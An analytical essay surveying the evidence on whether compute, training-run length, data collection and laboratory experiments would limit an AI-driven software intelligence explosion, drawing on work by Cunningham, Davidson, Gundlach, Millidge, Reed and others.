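Researchers' estimates of how much more compute would speed up their work don't show how much extra thinking would. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster. The magazine treats this as evidence that compute limits AI companies and the number of researchers does not. But the guess roughly fits two very different cases. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking,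 is 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight, ten times the compute makes research 4.6 times faster, and extra thinking could speed it up without limit. If σ is 0.5 and compute has nine-tenths of the weight, ten times the compute makes research 5.3 times faster, but unlimited thinking could speed it up by only 11%.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey that could distinguish these cases. Research managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If σ is 1, the combined gain equals the product of the two separate gains. A larger combined gain would mean the inputs are complements.

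The survey would cost little, but doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to distinguish between the values of *ρ* that matter most. With equal weights, doubling would increase research effort by a factor of 1.41 if *ρ* is 0 and 1.40 if it is −0.2, and no manager could tell the difference. With 100 times as many researchers, the factors would be 10 and 6. Managers could notice that difference, but none has experienced such a change.

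A more direct test would give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill have proposed randomising compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such experiments are expensive, and suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour in place of human labour. This could also let experiments test a wider range of labour, because a company can give one team 100 times as many AI agents as another much more easily than 100 times as many people. However, the results would apply only to the agents available at the time, and better agents might waste less compute.

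Such trials should limit what teams share, because a team with little compute may look productive by borrowing results from teams with more. The tasks should include improvements that have to work in large models, which only companies with a great deal of compute can check. The trials should also last long enough for teams to change their methods. If a team with many agents and few chips falls behind in the first month but catches up by the sixth, that would support Davidson's argument that σ rises with time, and show how long the adjustment takes.

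## Whether progress must wait for large training runs

Small experiments can suggest a better algorithm, but a company usually has to train a new model to benefit from it, and a large training run takes months. This could slow self-improvement even if AI researchers needed few experiments. Some algorithms may also be of little help except in training runs that are too large for the available chips.

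### Improvements that need scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the advances responsible. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. Then they compared how much computing each version needed to predict unseen text equally well.

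No single component doubled training efficiency. The largest gain, 87%, came from moving the step that keeps signals inside the network at a stable size. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 44%, and changing how the learning rate varies during training made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gives a prediction that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before the transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in the Model T because it doesn't suit the other parts, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates each part's contribution. Even after they added published estimates for advances they hadn't tested, such as better training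 data, the total gain was only about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that it helps more in larger training runs. When researchers trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they set a more demanding target for prediction. They extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold at the typical training budget of notable models in 2017, the year the transformer appeared. On the trends they measured, ten times as much compute roughly doubles the advantage.

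They estimate that the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets. Another scale-dependent change, training smaller models on more text for the same compute, multiplies that gain by 3.7. All the other improvements they counted multiply it by only 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, still short of Ho and colleagues' estimate but much closer to it.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year for the largest models. These rates roughly match gains of 100-fold and 22,000-fold over 11 years, while the 3,360-fold total equals 2.1-fold a year. The same algorithms can produce different rates because training budgets for leading models grew about fourfold a year. A developer that trained only small models would have gained only what transformers offer at small scale, while a leading company's advantage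 from using transformers kept growing.

The exact totals are uncertain because the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two trends were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anything from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range.

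This matters for *r*, the returns to research, because growth in compute can be mistaken for a stream of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. These models become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but show no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient. If some of the historical trend came from growing compute in this way, modellers have overestimated how much research effort contributed to it.

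Eth and Davidson raised this possibility before the experiments, suggesting that researchers might have been picking the easiest discoveries at each new scale. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not do this. Partly for this reason, and partly because experiments also need compute, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, so an explosion is now possible in most of the range rather than all of it.

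### Better algorithms on a fixed training budget

Most models of self-improvement assume that capability is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Doubling either one has the same effect, so better algorithms can make up for any shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case of scale dependence:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

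where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose *T* is 100 and *A* is 20, so capability is 2,000. Raising *A* to 100 raises capability to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the smaller number is still 100. With training compute fixed, capability can never exceed *T*².

The extra algorithms would become useful once the company had more compute. If it doubled its training compute to 200, capability would rise fourfold, to 40,000. Automated researchers could therefore develop algorithms long before there were enough chips to use them, and each new delivery of chips would then bring an unusually large jump in capability.

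A company could also increase *T* somewhat without new chips. OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs, so it could have made them up to ten times larger by giving up all other uses of that compute. It could also have trained for longer. But a company can shift all its compute to final training runs only once, and training for longer slows progress.

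The real effect is probably much milder than in the extreme model. A transformer keeps most of its advantage when compute falls severalfold, and even small models have become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the most important algorithms needed scale because companies expected compute to keep growing and had little reason to look for algorithms that made the most of small runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for different algorithms, and rapid self-improvement might still be possible.

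They report elsewhere that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards, by a factor of 700. That is about 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the estimate for the largest models, and none of it came from switching from LSTMs to transformers, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. The comparison isn't exact, because training time also falls when programmers use chips better, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted only calculations. But it does suggest that small runs can improve quickly.

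AI agents have found it harder to keep improving small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. People working on the same problem improved more steadily, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agent's result comes from a single run, and a better agent might get further.

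### Finding large-scale algorithms with small experiments

In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), James Tillman argues that scale dependence could count either for or against a software intelligence explosion. The case against is that past progress looks slower when compute is held fixed. Using figures from Gundlach and colleagues, he calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute budgets grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant, small budget. Almost all of the progress at the small budget came from the transformer. Without another discovery of that size, it would have been slower still.

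The case for an intelligence explosion is that past progress may be a poor guide to future progress. New algorithms may become useful at each level of compute, and nobody knows how many will be available at levels that companies haven't reached. If an explosion began with 100,000 times today's training compute, AI systems might find many improvements that would be useless now. This possibility makes the outcome less certain, but it is a weaker argument than a measured trend because the undiscovered algorithms could also be few or unimportant.

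Tillman also thinks that larger experiments make good ideas easier to recognise. Researchers compare a new algorithm with an old one that they have spent years tuning. If the new algorithm is only slightly better at small scale, a poor first version may perform worse than the old one, but if it is a hundred times better at large scale, even a badly written version will perform better. More compute can therefore make up for some lack of judgement.

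Automated researchers with small budgets could test many ideas, but the most valuable ones might look no better than minor adjustments when tested on small models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might even make small models worse while improving large ones. The automated researchers would have to test each idea at several model sizes and predict which gains would grow with size.

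The experiments on transformers and LSTMs suggest that small training runs can show which designs will do better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran the final versions in three days on eight older chips, and the transformer's growing advantage was already visible. But they knew in advance which comparison to make. An AI system would have to decide which comparisons to make among thousands of untested ideas, and would still need a large run to confirm that the trend continued.

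All of this evidence comes from pretraining. Tillman expects later training on problems with checkable answers to depend on scale as well, because a model can't learn from its successes until it can solve some of the problems. He knows of no conclusive evidence on this.

### Why a training run takes months

The largest training runs take three months or more partly because training consists of steps that have to happen in order. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples and use the results to adjust the model's parameters slightly so that it makes smaller errors. The next step starts from the new parameters, so it can't begin until the current step finishes. If each step takes ten seconds, a 100-day run has 864,000 steps.

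More chips can shorten a training run by dividing up the work within each step, until they spend most of their time exchanging results. They can also process larger batches, so that the model needs fewer steps. But beyond a certain batch size, the additional examples add little new information about how to change the parameters. Practice on long tasks adds another delay, since the model has to finish an attempt before it can learn from the result.

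The length of a three-month training run is nevertheless partly a choice. Eth and Davidson describe it as a compromise between the value of finishing early and the cost of computing, including how fast that cost is expected to fall. During an intelligence explosion, a model would go out of date sooner, so companies would have more reason to finish early.

Better algorithms would help AI companies shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson suggest that if a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could make the next run a third as long and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. By repeating this, it could bring the length of a run close to zero. They conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

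For this to work, each run has to be shorter than the last by a substantial fraction. If runs took 100, 90, 85 and 82.5 days, with each reduction half as large as the one before, no run would take less than 80 days. Eth and Davidson also accept that a company might not be able to both keep shortening its runs and improve its models fast enough for progress to accelerate.

### What a company gives up for speed

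Suppose a company's training run takes 100 days on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency halves the compute needed to train a given model. Each doubling then lets the company finish sooner, train a more capable model in the same time, or do some of each. The next table shows the length of the run and the model's effective training compute relative to the first model's.

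| Gain in efficiency | All into speed | Split evenly | All into capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50 days, 1× | 71 days, 1.4× | 100 days, 2× |
| 4-fold | 25 days, 1× | 50 days, 2× | 100 days, 4× |
| 32-fold | 3 days, 1× | 18 days, 5.7× | 100 days, 32× |
| 1,024-fold | 2 hours, 1× | 3 days, 32× | 100 days, 1,024× |

If the company uses the whole saving to train faster, any number of runs fits into 200 days, but the last model is no more capable than the first. The last model might still be useful, because an algorithm that reduces the compute needed for training may also reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. The company could then run more equally capable AI researchers.

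Suppose the company wants a model with 32 times the effective compute, and trains one model at the start and another after each doubling of efficiency. If it uses the whole saving to increase capability, it needs five doublings and six runs, which take 600 days. If it splits the saving evenly between capability and shorter runs, it needs ten doublings and eleven runs, but the runs take only 334 days in total, 266 fewer.

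If research and training take turns, the even split is faster overall only when those five doublings take less than about 53 days each. Efficiency currently doubles every six months or so, which makes the even split slower, but it would be faster if AI researchers could double efficiency every few weeks. If progress does get that fast, long training runs would limit it less than they seem to today.

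When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, shortening training runs sacrifices more capability, because a shorter run on the same chips is also a smaller one. In the standard model, doubling *A* and halving *T* leaves capability unchanged. In the extreme model, if both start at 100, the same change cuts capability from 10,000 to 2,500. The measured trends imply a much smaller loss. Cutting a run to a tenth of its length would roughly halve the transformer's advantage over an LSTM.

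### How delay affects the feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds a delay to the growth model. He considers a small extra improvement to an AI system. After a delay *D*, the time needed to turn the improvement into a working successor, it makes research more productive, with strength *g*. It also leaves harder problems for the next researchers, with strength *h*. Let *v* be the general pace of progress and *m* the rate at which the effect of the improvement grows. In slightly different letters from Burtsev's, the result is

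*m* + *v* × *h* = *v* × *g* × e^(−*m* × *D*).

When *m* is zero, the effect neither grows nor shrinks, and the equation reduces to *g* = *h*, which does not contain the delay. However long training takes, improvements lead to larger improvements if *g*/*h* is above 1, and their effects die away if it is below 1. The ratio works like the number *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, where late neutrons slowed the reaction but did not stop it.

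The delay does limit how fast the effect can grow. When research is extremely fast, *v* is very large and the *m* on the left hardly matters. The growth rate then approaches ln(*g*/*h*)/*D*, so the effect multiplies by *g*/*h* once per cycle. If *g*/*h* is 2 and a cycle takes 100 days, the effect doubles every 100 days, even if the AI researchers think infinitely fast. If *g*/*h* is 1.2, doubling takes 380 days.

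A shorter cycle raises this limit only if the company doesn't give up too much capability to get it. Cutting the cycle from 100 days to 50 brings no benefit if the ratio falls from 4 to 2 as a result. Training is also only part of the cycle. If a company spends 80 days training a model and 20 days testing it, instantaneous training would still leave a 20-day cycle.

The equation describes small changes to an existing trend, so it can show whether acceleration would begin but not how far it would go. In Burtsev's fuller model, research gets harder as AI systems approach the limits of a given approach, and the acceleration eventually ends. He offers his numerical scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

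### The lack of direct evidence

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from several leading AI companies, write that there is no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes, such as large training runs, could limit AI progress. They mention that companies could work around any such limit by making training more efficient or by continuing to improve the same model after pretraining, but they think it is unclear how much either could help.

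The second approach has had some success. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolds, which need much less computing than a new pretraining run. A single technique often improved performance on a particular kind of task as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as an increase of about 100 times. But a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to others, and the gains could run out before the next large run finishes.

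Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much training runs and experiments slow their progress. An observer would need to know both how long each run took and how much each new model improved the research that led to the next. Run length alone would be ambiguous, because runs might get shorter if self-improvement was speeding up or if a company had decided to accept weaker models to get them sooner.

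## Whether collecting data limits progress

A model needs data to learn from, however fast a company can train it. Some training data already exist, and computers can generate other kinds in minutes. But some data come only from people, or from waiting to observe an outcome. If AI systems need a lot of this slower data, faster thinking won't be enough to make them improve quickly.

### What models learn from

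In pretraining, models learn from existing text, mostly web pages. Later they learn from demonstrations, in which an expert carries out a task step by step. Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as demonstrations.

Models also practise on problems with checkable answers. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in the publication Transformer, describes how an AI system can write many mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers are verified, and use them as training data. Finally, models can learn by acting in the real world or in a practice environment, which is a simulated setting with a built-in score. Simulated experience can be very quick, as when the program AlphaZero mastered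 chess in four hours of playing against itself.

| Kind of data | What it takes to get more | Can a computer produce it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing text | Better selection, or people writing more | It can select and rewrite text, but can't report what nobody has recorded |
| Expert demonstrations | Experts' working time | Partly, if a model can do the task well by thinking for longer |
| Problems with checkable answers | Computing, and a reliable way to check | Largely, in mathematics and programming |
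| Experience in simulations | Computing, and a simulation close enough to the real task | Yes, once somebody has built the simulation |
| Experience in the real world | Access to the setting, and calendar time | No |

Suppose a company wants a model that can manage year-long projects. A thousand copies of the model could each run a different project, but the company would wait a year to learn which ones succeeded, and another year to find out whether the lessons helped. It could score intermediate steps instead, which Davidson thinks could provide much more data per task. But scoring them requires knowing which early steps lead to success, and in unfamiliar work that may be clear only after some projects have finished.

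Davidson also separates shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, a breakdown he credits to Herbie Bradley. A company may need more of the data it already has, better demonstrations of the same skills, or examples of a skill its data doesn't show. In the last case, it might have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anyone built them.

### How much past progress came from better data

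The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, which has practically the same design and training setup as the older model Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to resemble benchmark tasks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still knows more about things benchmarks don't test, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

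Much of the newer data is expensive. AI companies pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they buy practice environments that closely copy websites such as Airbnb and Amazon. According to Millidge, Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

If Millidge is right, automated researchers may not be able to repeat past gains by thought alone, because some of those gains came from paying people for what they knew. Estimates of *r*, the returns to research, would also leave out an important input, the experts who supplied the data. Millidge expects human-level AI slightly later as a result. He thinks a system that needs experts to cover every skill in such detail still lacks something essential to learning.

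Millidge offered little detailed evidence beyond his experience in the field, but as a test he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and his collaborators, describes a similar experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models with combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest compute budget, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. If the two gains were independent, they would have multiplied to a factor of 44, so the separate figures probably overstate each change's contribution.

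The experiment supports Millidge, but only for small models. Patel and his collaborators point out that bad text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model has room to learn almost anything useful. Strict filtering can hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times. They also think the main achievement of model research was to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs.

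Anson Ho weighs both explanations in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He thinks better data explain much of the past gain in efficiency. The effect can be large. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one's outputs, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute used to train the larger model. However, some studies that tried to exclude such models still found very fast progress, and Ho isn't convinced that the numbers support the data explanation.

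Millidge also notes that progress from better data may depend less on large training runs. For example, a company might be able to keep improving its practice environments without more chips. His argument therefore makes data look like a more serious limit and training compute a less serious one.

Automated researchers could do some of this work on data. Patel and his collaborators report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in pretraining data are easy to test by experiment. An AI system could train small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that worked best. But most of the collections in their experiment come from the same archive of web pages, which limits the gains from choosing more carefully. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think that filtering gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the data used after pretraining, because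 AI systems could help design new practice environments.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Practice environments still depend heavily on people. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for leading AI companies, told Transformer that human expertise is a severe bottleneck. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, for example, his company needs experts in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. He warned that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

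AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer, compared with tens of billions on compute. More money can attract more experts, but it can't immediately produce records of work that nobody has documented. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance organisation, told Transformer that AI research itself involves many skills that nobody has documented, including judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. He imagined every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Even then, he said, collecting enough recordings to begin would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use them. He expects such delays to add up to several years.

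Davidson largely accepts that data could delay the automation of AI research. Companies have plenty of code but far fewer examples of good research judgement, and training AI systems on one kind of task still seems to help only a little with others. If training continues to transfer this poorly, companies may need separate data for most parts of a researcher's job. Davidson disagrees with Reed mainly about what happens after AI systems can do that job.

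### Why a software explosion might not need more data

Davidson first argues that software progress reduces the need for data. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extend the trend in efficiency, and a more efficient method reaches the same capability with less compute and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment. With a fixed stock of chips, a company couldn't train on vastly more data anyway, because processing each additional word takes compute.

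This answers concerns about the quantity of data well, but concerns about its quality less well, because a model that learns faster from better examples written by experts also counts as more efficient. Davidson recognises this problem and expects data to become harder to improve beyond a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best examples and practice tasks that companies can easily get from people and their existing work. Above that level, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any they had learned from, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer. He thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

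He calls another expected slowdown the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it, as well as the original paper. If AI systems invented a replacement, none of that material would exist for it, so they might be worse at using it than they are at using the transformer. They could write the material themselves, but models often learn less from AI-generated text than from human text.

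Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating. In his example, AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data makes both steps 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, which is still much faster. He would be surprised if these slowdowns more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

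The example assumes that both steps slow down by the same proportion. If the first took 50% longer and the second took six times as long, each would take six months and there would be no acceleration. Davidson expects similar slowdowns because human data would be equally unavailable for both steps. That is plausible, but generating useful data could get harder as the systems improve. He points out that data in many areas are already close to the best human quality, so if software progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

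### Learning more from less

Davidson's next argument concerns sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. People are far more sample-efficient than today's language models, which learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever reads or hears. Davidson takes the human brain as proof that much better learning methods are possible, and expects automated researchers working inside a data centre to find them.

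They could look for better training algorithms or entirely new kinds of AI system. They could also improve in-context learning, in which a model learns from material supplied while it is running, without changing its parameters. This already takes far fewer examples than training, but it is less flexible than human learning and doesn't work over such long periods. Davidson thinks models would need to store what they learn as internal "thoughts" instead of words. Another possibility is to generate many practice examples from a little real data.

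In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says it isn't clear that the sample efficiency of training has improved much in the last few years, because companies have mainly used more and better data. Davidson is also unsure how much it has improved. Past gains in algorithmic efficiency are therefore weak evidence that sample efficiency would rise quickly, even with far more researchers working on it.

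One reader of Davidson's essay suggested that research judgement has to keep up with new discoveries, which may require a system that can learn from only a few examples. If so, progress might not accelerate until AI systems were about as sample-efficient as people, and they would have to get there without help from the explosion. Davidson expects AI systems to match human researchers before they become that sample-efficient, by making up for weaker learning with speed, numbers and broad knowledge.

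### From laboratory tasks to the world

Davidson argues that such a learner would need little real-world experience. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI companies would have more than 300 years of experience of each job. An AI system could learn work specific to one person by following that person around like an apprentice. He guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

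Critics doubt that an AI developed on computer tasks would do well on other tasks. Davidson replies that they confuse a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both games. The transformer likewise spread from language to images, sound and robot control. Researchers could develop a learning method on some computer tasks, test it on very different ones, such as using accounting software or playing online games, and then try it on a few real jobs.

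These examples show that a learning method can work in many fields, but not that it needs little data in each. AlphaZero could play as many games as needed under exact rules, and transformers usually need large amounts of data in each field. People are better evidence, since the same brain can learn hunting or physics, though even people often need years of practice to become experts.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) objects that sample efficiency doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. For most jobs, he argues, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work. Training a model on these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is an exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself.

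Reed also doubts that researchers in an isolated data centre could tell whether their learning method was improving at real work. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix faults in existing software. This problem could be worse in business, where success depends on what customers will buy and how competitors react. Reed thinks a simulation can't supply that information, because nobody knows it until a company tries to sell something.

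This is a strong argument against expecting an isolated data centre to produce an AI system that is already good at everything. It is weaker against Davidson's proposal, which allows for testing in real jobs and several months of data collection afterwards. A few months might be enough to learn office tasks that take hours or days. But 300 years' worth of recordings made over four months wouldn't cover any year-long project from start to finish. A good learner might combine parts of different projects with old records of how similar ones ended, though it would still have to wait to test its own decisions. The same applies to physical science experiments that take years.

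Companies may also refuse to share their data, for fear of helping competitors. Davidson thinks AI companies could pay them well, or train a separate system for each customer. But he gives an example of how a sale could fail. Suppose three companies earn $1 each, and their combined profits would rise to $9 if all of them sold their data. If only two sell, combined profits rise to $5, and the one that doesn't sell gets $4 because its data are now scarce. When all three sell, at least one gets no more than $3, so it would do better not to sell. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

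### Narrow and broad capability

A lack of data could therefore hold back broad capability, which raises economic output, while narrow capability, which improves algorithms, accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen. Let *S* be the percentage by which algorithmic improvement speeds up when efficiency rises by 1%. In the growth equation for fully automated research, *S* is 1 + *λ* − *β*. Efficiency keeps accelerating if *S* is above 1.

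Broad capability also depends on how much it gains from better algorithms. Let *q* be the percentage change in that gain when efficiency rises by 1%. Broad capability accelerates only if

*S* + *q* > 1.

If *S* is 1.3 and *q* is −0.5, their sum is 0.8. Once efficiency has risen a hundredfold, it grows about four times as fast as at the start, but broad capability grows at only 40% of its original rate. A shortage of data about other kinds of work could make *q* negative.

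Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the equivalent of *q* for the Epoch Capabilities Index is close to zero, because scores have risen fairly steadily with each multiplication of training compute. But the index covers only what benchmarks can measure, and models could improve more slowly on work that is harder to score.

The division between narrow and broad is also a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It could spread further if AI systems discovered a way to keep learning from very few examples while in use, as Davidson expects. But agents' failures at open-ended research suggest that even AI research may need some of the broader abilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

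Selling AI systems could gradually relieve the shortage of data. Better systems earn more money, which pays for more data, and people who use them at work generate data too. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback, along with better algorithms, can help accelerate progress. Reed suggests that AI companies might take over whole lines of business to get data. Progress could still be fast, but it would depend on how quickly customers adopt each system and how long their work takes to produce results.

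## Whether better reasoning can replace laboratory experiments

While an AI system waits for new data, it could try to learn more from the data it already has. Scientists often miss things in their own results, and a better reasoner would presumably miss fewer. This matters most in fields such as biology and medicine, where one experiment can take months.

### How much an observation can teach

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* makes an extreme version of this argument. In its world, the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards, and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common. The stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern that lasts about a month and a half and contains 4,194,304 bits. More patterns follow, and they turn out to be frames of a video from a universe with five dimensions of space. People have ten years to think about each frame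 before the next arrives, and by the fifth, their theory of that universe's physics predicts the frame almost exactly.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. He accepts a limit, since one extra bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But this limit still allows a reasoner to learn a great deal from very little data, since twenty perfectly informative bits could pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones.

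A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that most of the bits in a video contain no information about gravity. The first few frames might reveal that solid objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate as they fall. After that, each frame adds less, and none shows what causes the acceleration. Two apples falling side by side attract each other too weakly for a viewer to see, so the video would seem to count against the idea that masses attract. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with 160-kilogram balls and enclose it to keep out the wind.

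Many other theories fit the same frames. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the observation that someone in a closed box can't tell these situations apart. titotal also revealed that the post's pictures of an apple and grass were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

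Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, while titotal mostly argues that it would have no good reason to believe the theory, so the two arguments are more compatible than they look. One commenter objected that general relativity might seem as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in the mathematics. That could lead such a mind to favour general relativity from the start, but it wouldn't confirm the theory. The two theories' predictions for a falling apple differ by around one part in a billion, and if they predict the same pixels, thinking about the pixels can't show which theory is right. Better reasoning can produce the right theory sooner and identify the observation that would test it, but somebody still has to make that observation unless it already exists, as it did for Mercury's orbit.

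The characters in the story also have a great deal of time and computing power. They have half a billion years to plan what takes three days for the aliens. In a 2024 comment on an animated version posted by Writer, titotal pointed out that the characters can compute with a whole universe and do real experiments, whereas an AI system has only the computers people give it. Even so, the characters learn much of what they need by reading the aliens' physics papers, and they finally act by sending orders to alien laboratories.

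### Calculating instead of measuring

In chemistry and biology, the relevant laws of physics are known. A reasoner could in principle use them to calculate the result of an experiment without doing it, but exact calculations require far too much computation. Every electron affects every other, so a reasoner can't work out their positions one at a time. If each electron can be in any of ten places along each of three dimensions, describing 28 electrons takes 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a typical protein has thousands of atoms and even more electrons.

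Scientists therefore use approximations. One common method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of electrons, so if 100 electrons take a minute, 10,000 take about two years. The simplest versions can also be badly wrong. For example, they often underestimate a semiconductor's band gap, which determines the colour of an LED, by half. More accurate methods take even longer.

Approximate calculations still save a lot of laboratory work. Researchers can screen thousands of possible materials by computer and make only the most promising few. Cleverer researchers would probably find better approximations, and nobody knows how good these could get. But the researchers would have to compare their approximations with measurements to find out where the approximations fail.

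Chaotic systems are especially hard to predict because small differences in their starting conditions grow until they dominate the outcome. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about ten days. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* accepts that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed, but argues that it could not recover the information that chaos makes unpredictable.

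### What AlphaFold replaced

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is the best example of computing in place of laboratory work. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain.

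*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. It estimates that determining them in laboratories would have taken 300 billion hours of research, or about 1,500 hours per structure.

AlphaFold's developers needed laboratory data to predict how proteins fold, whereas the people in Yudkowsky's story solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding by thinking about it for a century or so. The version of AlphaFold that made the breakthrough in 2020 learned from about 170,000 structures, which laboratories had measured over decades and shared in a public archive founded in 1971. It also compared the genetic sequences of related proteins from many species, which laboratories had collected too, because two parts of a chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch when the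 protein folds.

AlphaFold produced more than a thousand predictions for every measured structure. This avoided a huge amount of laboratory work, but it came after about half a century of measurement. A system that learned more from each structure might have needed fewer of them, though it is hard to say how many fewer. Decades of careful physics-based modelling, which relied less on measured structures, had worked much less well.

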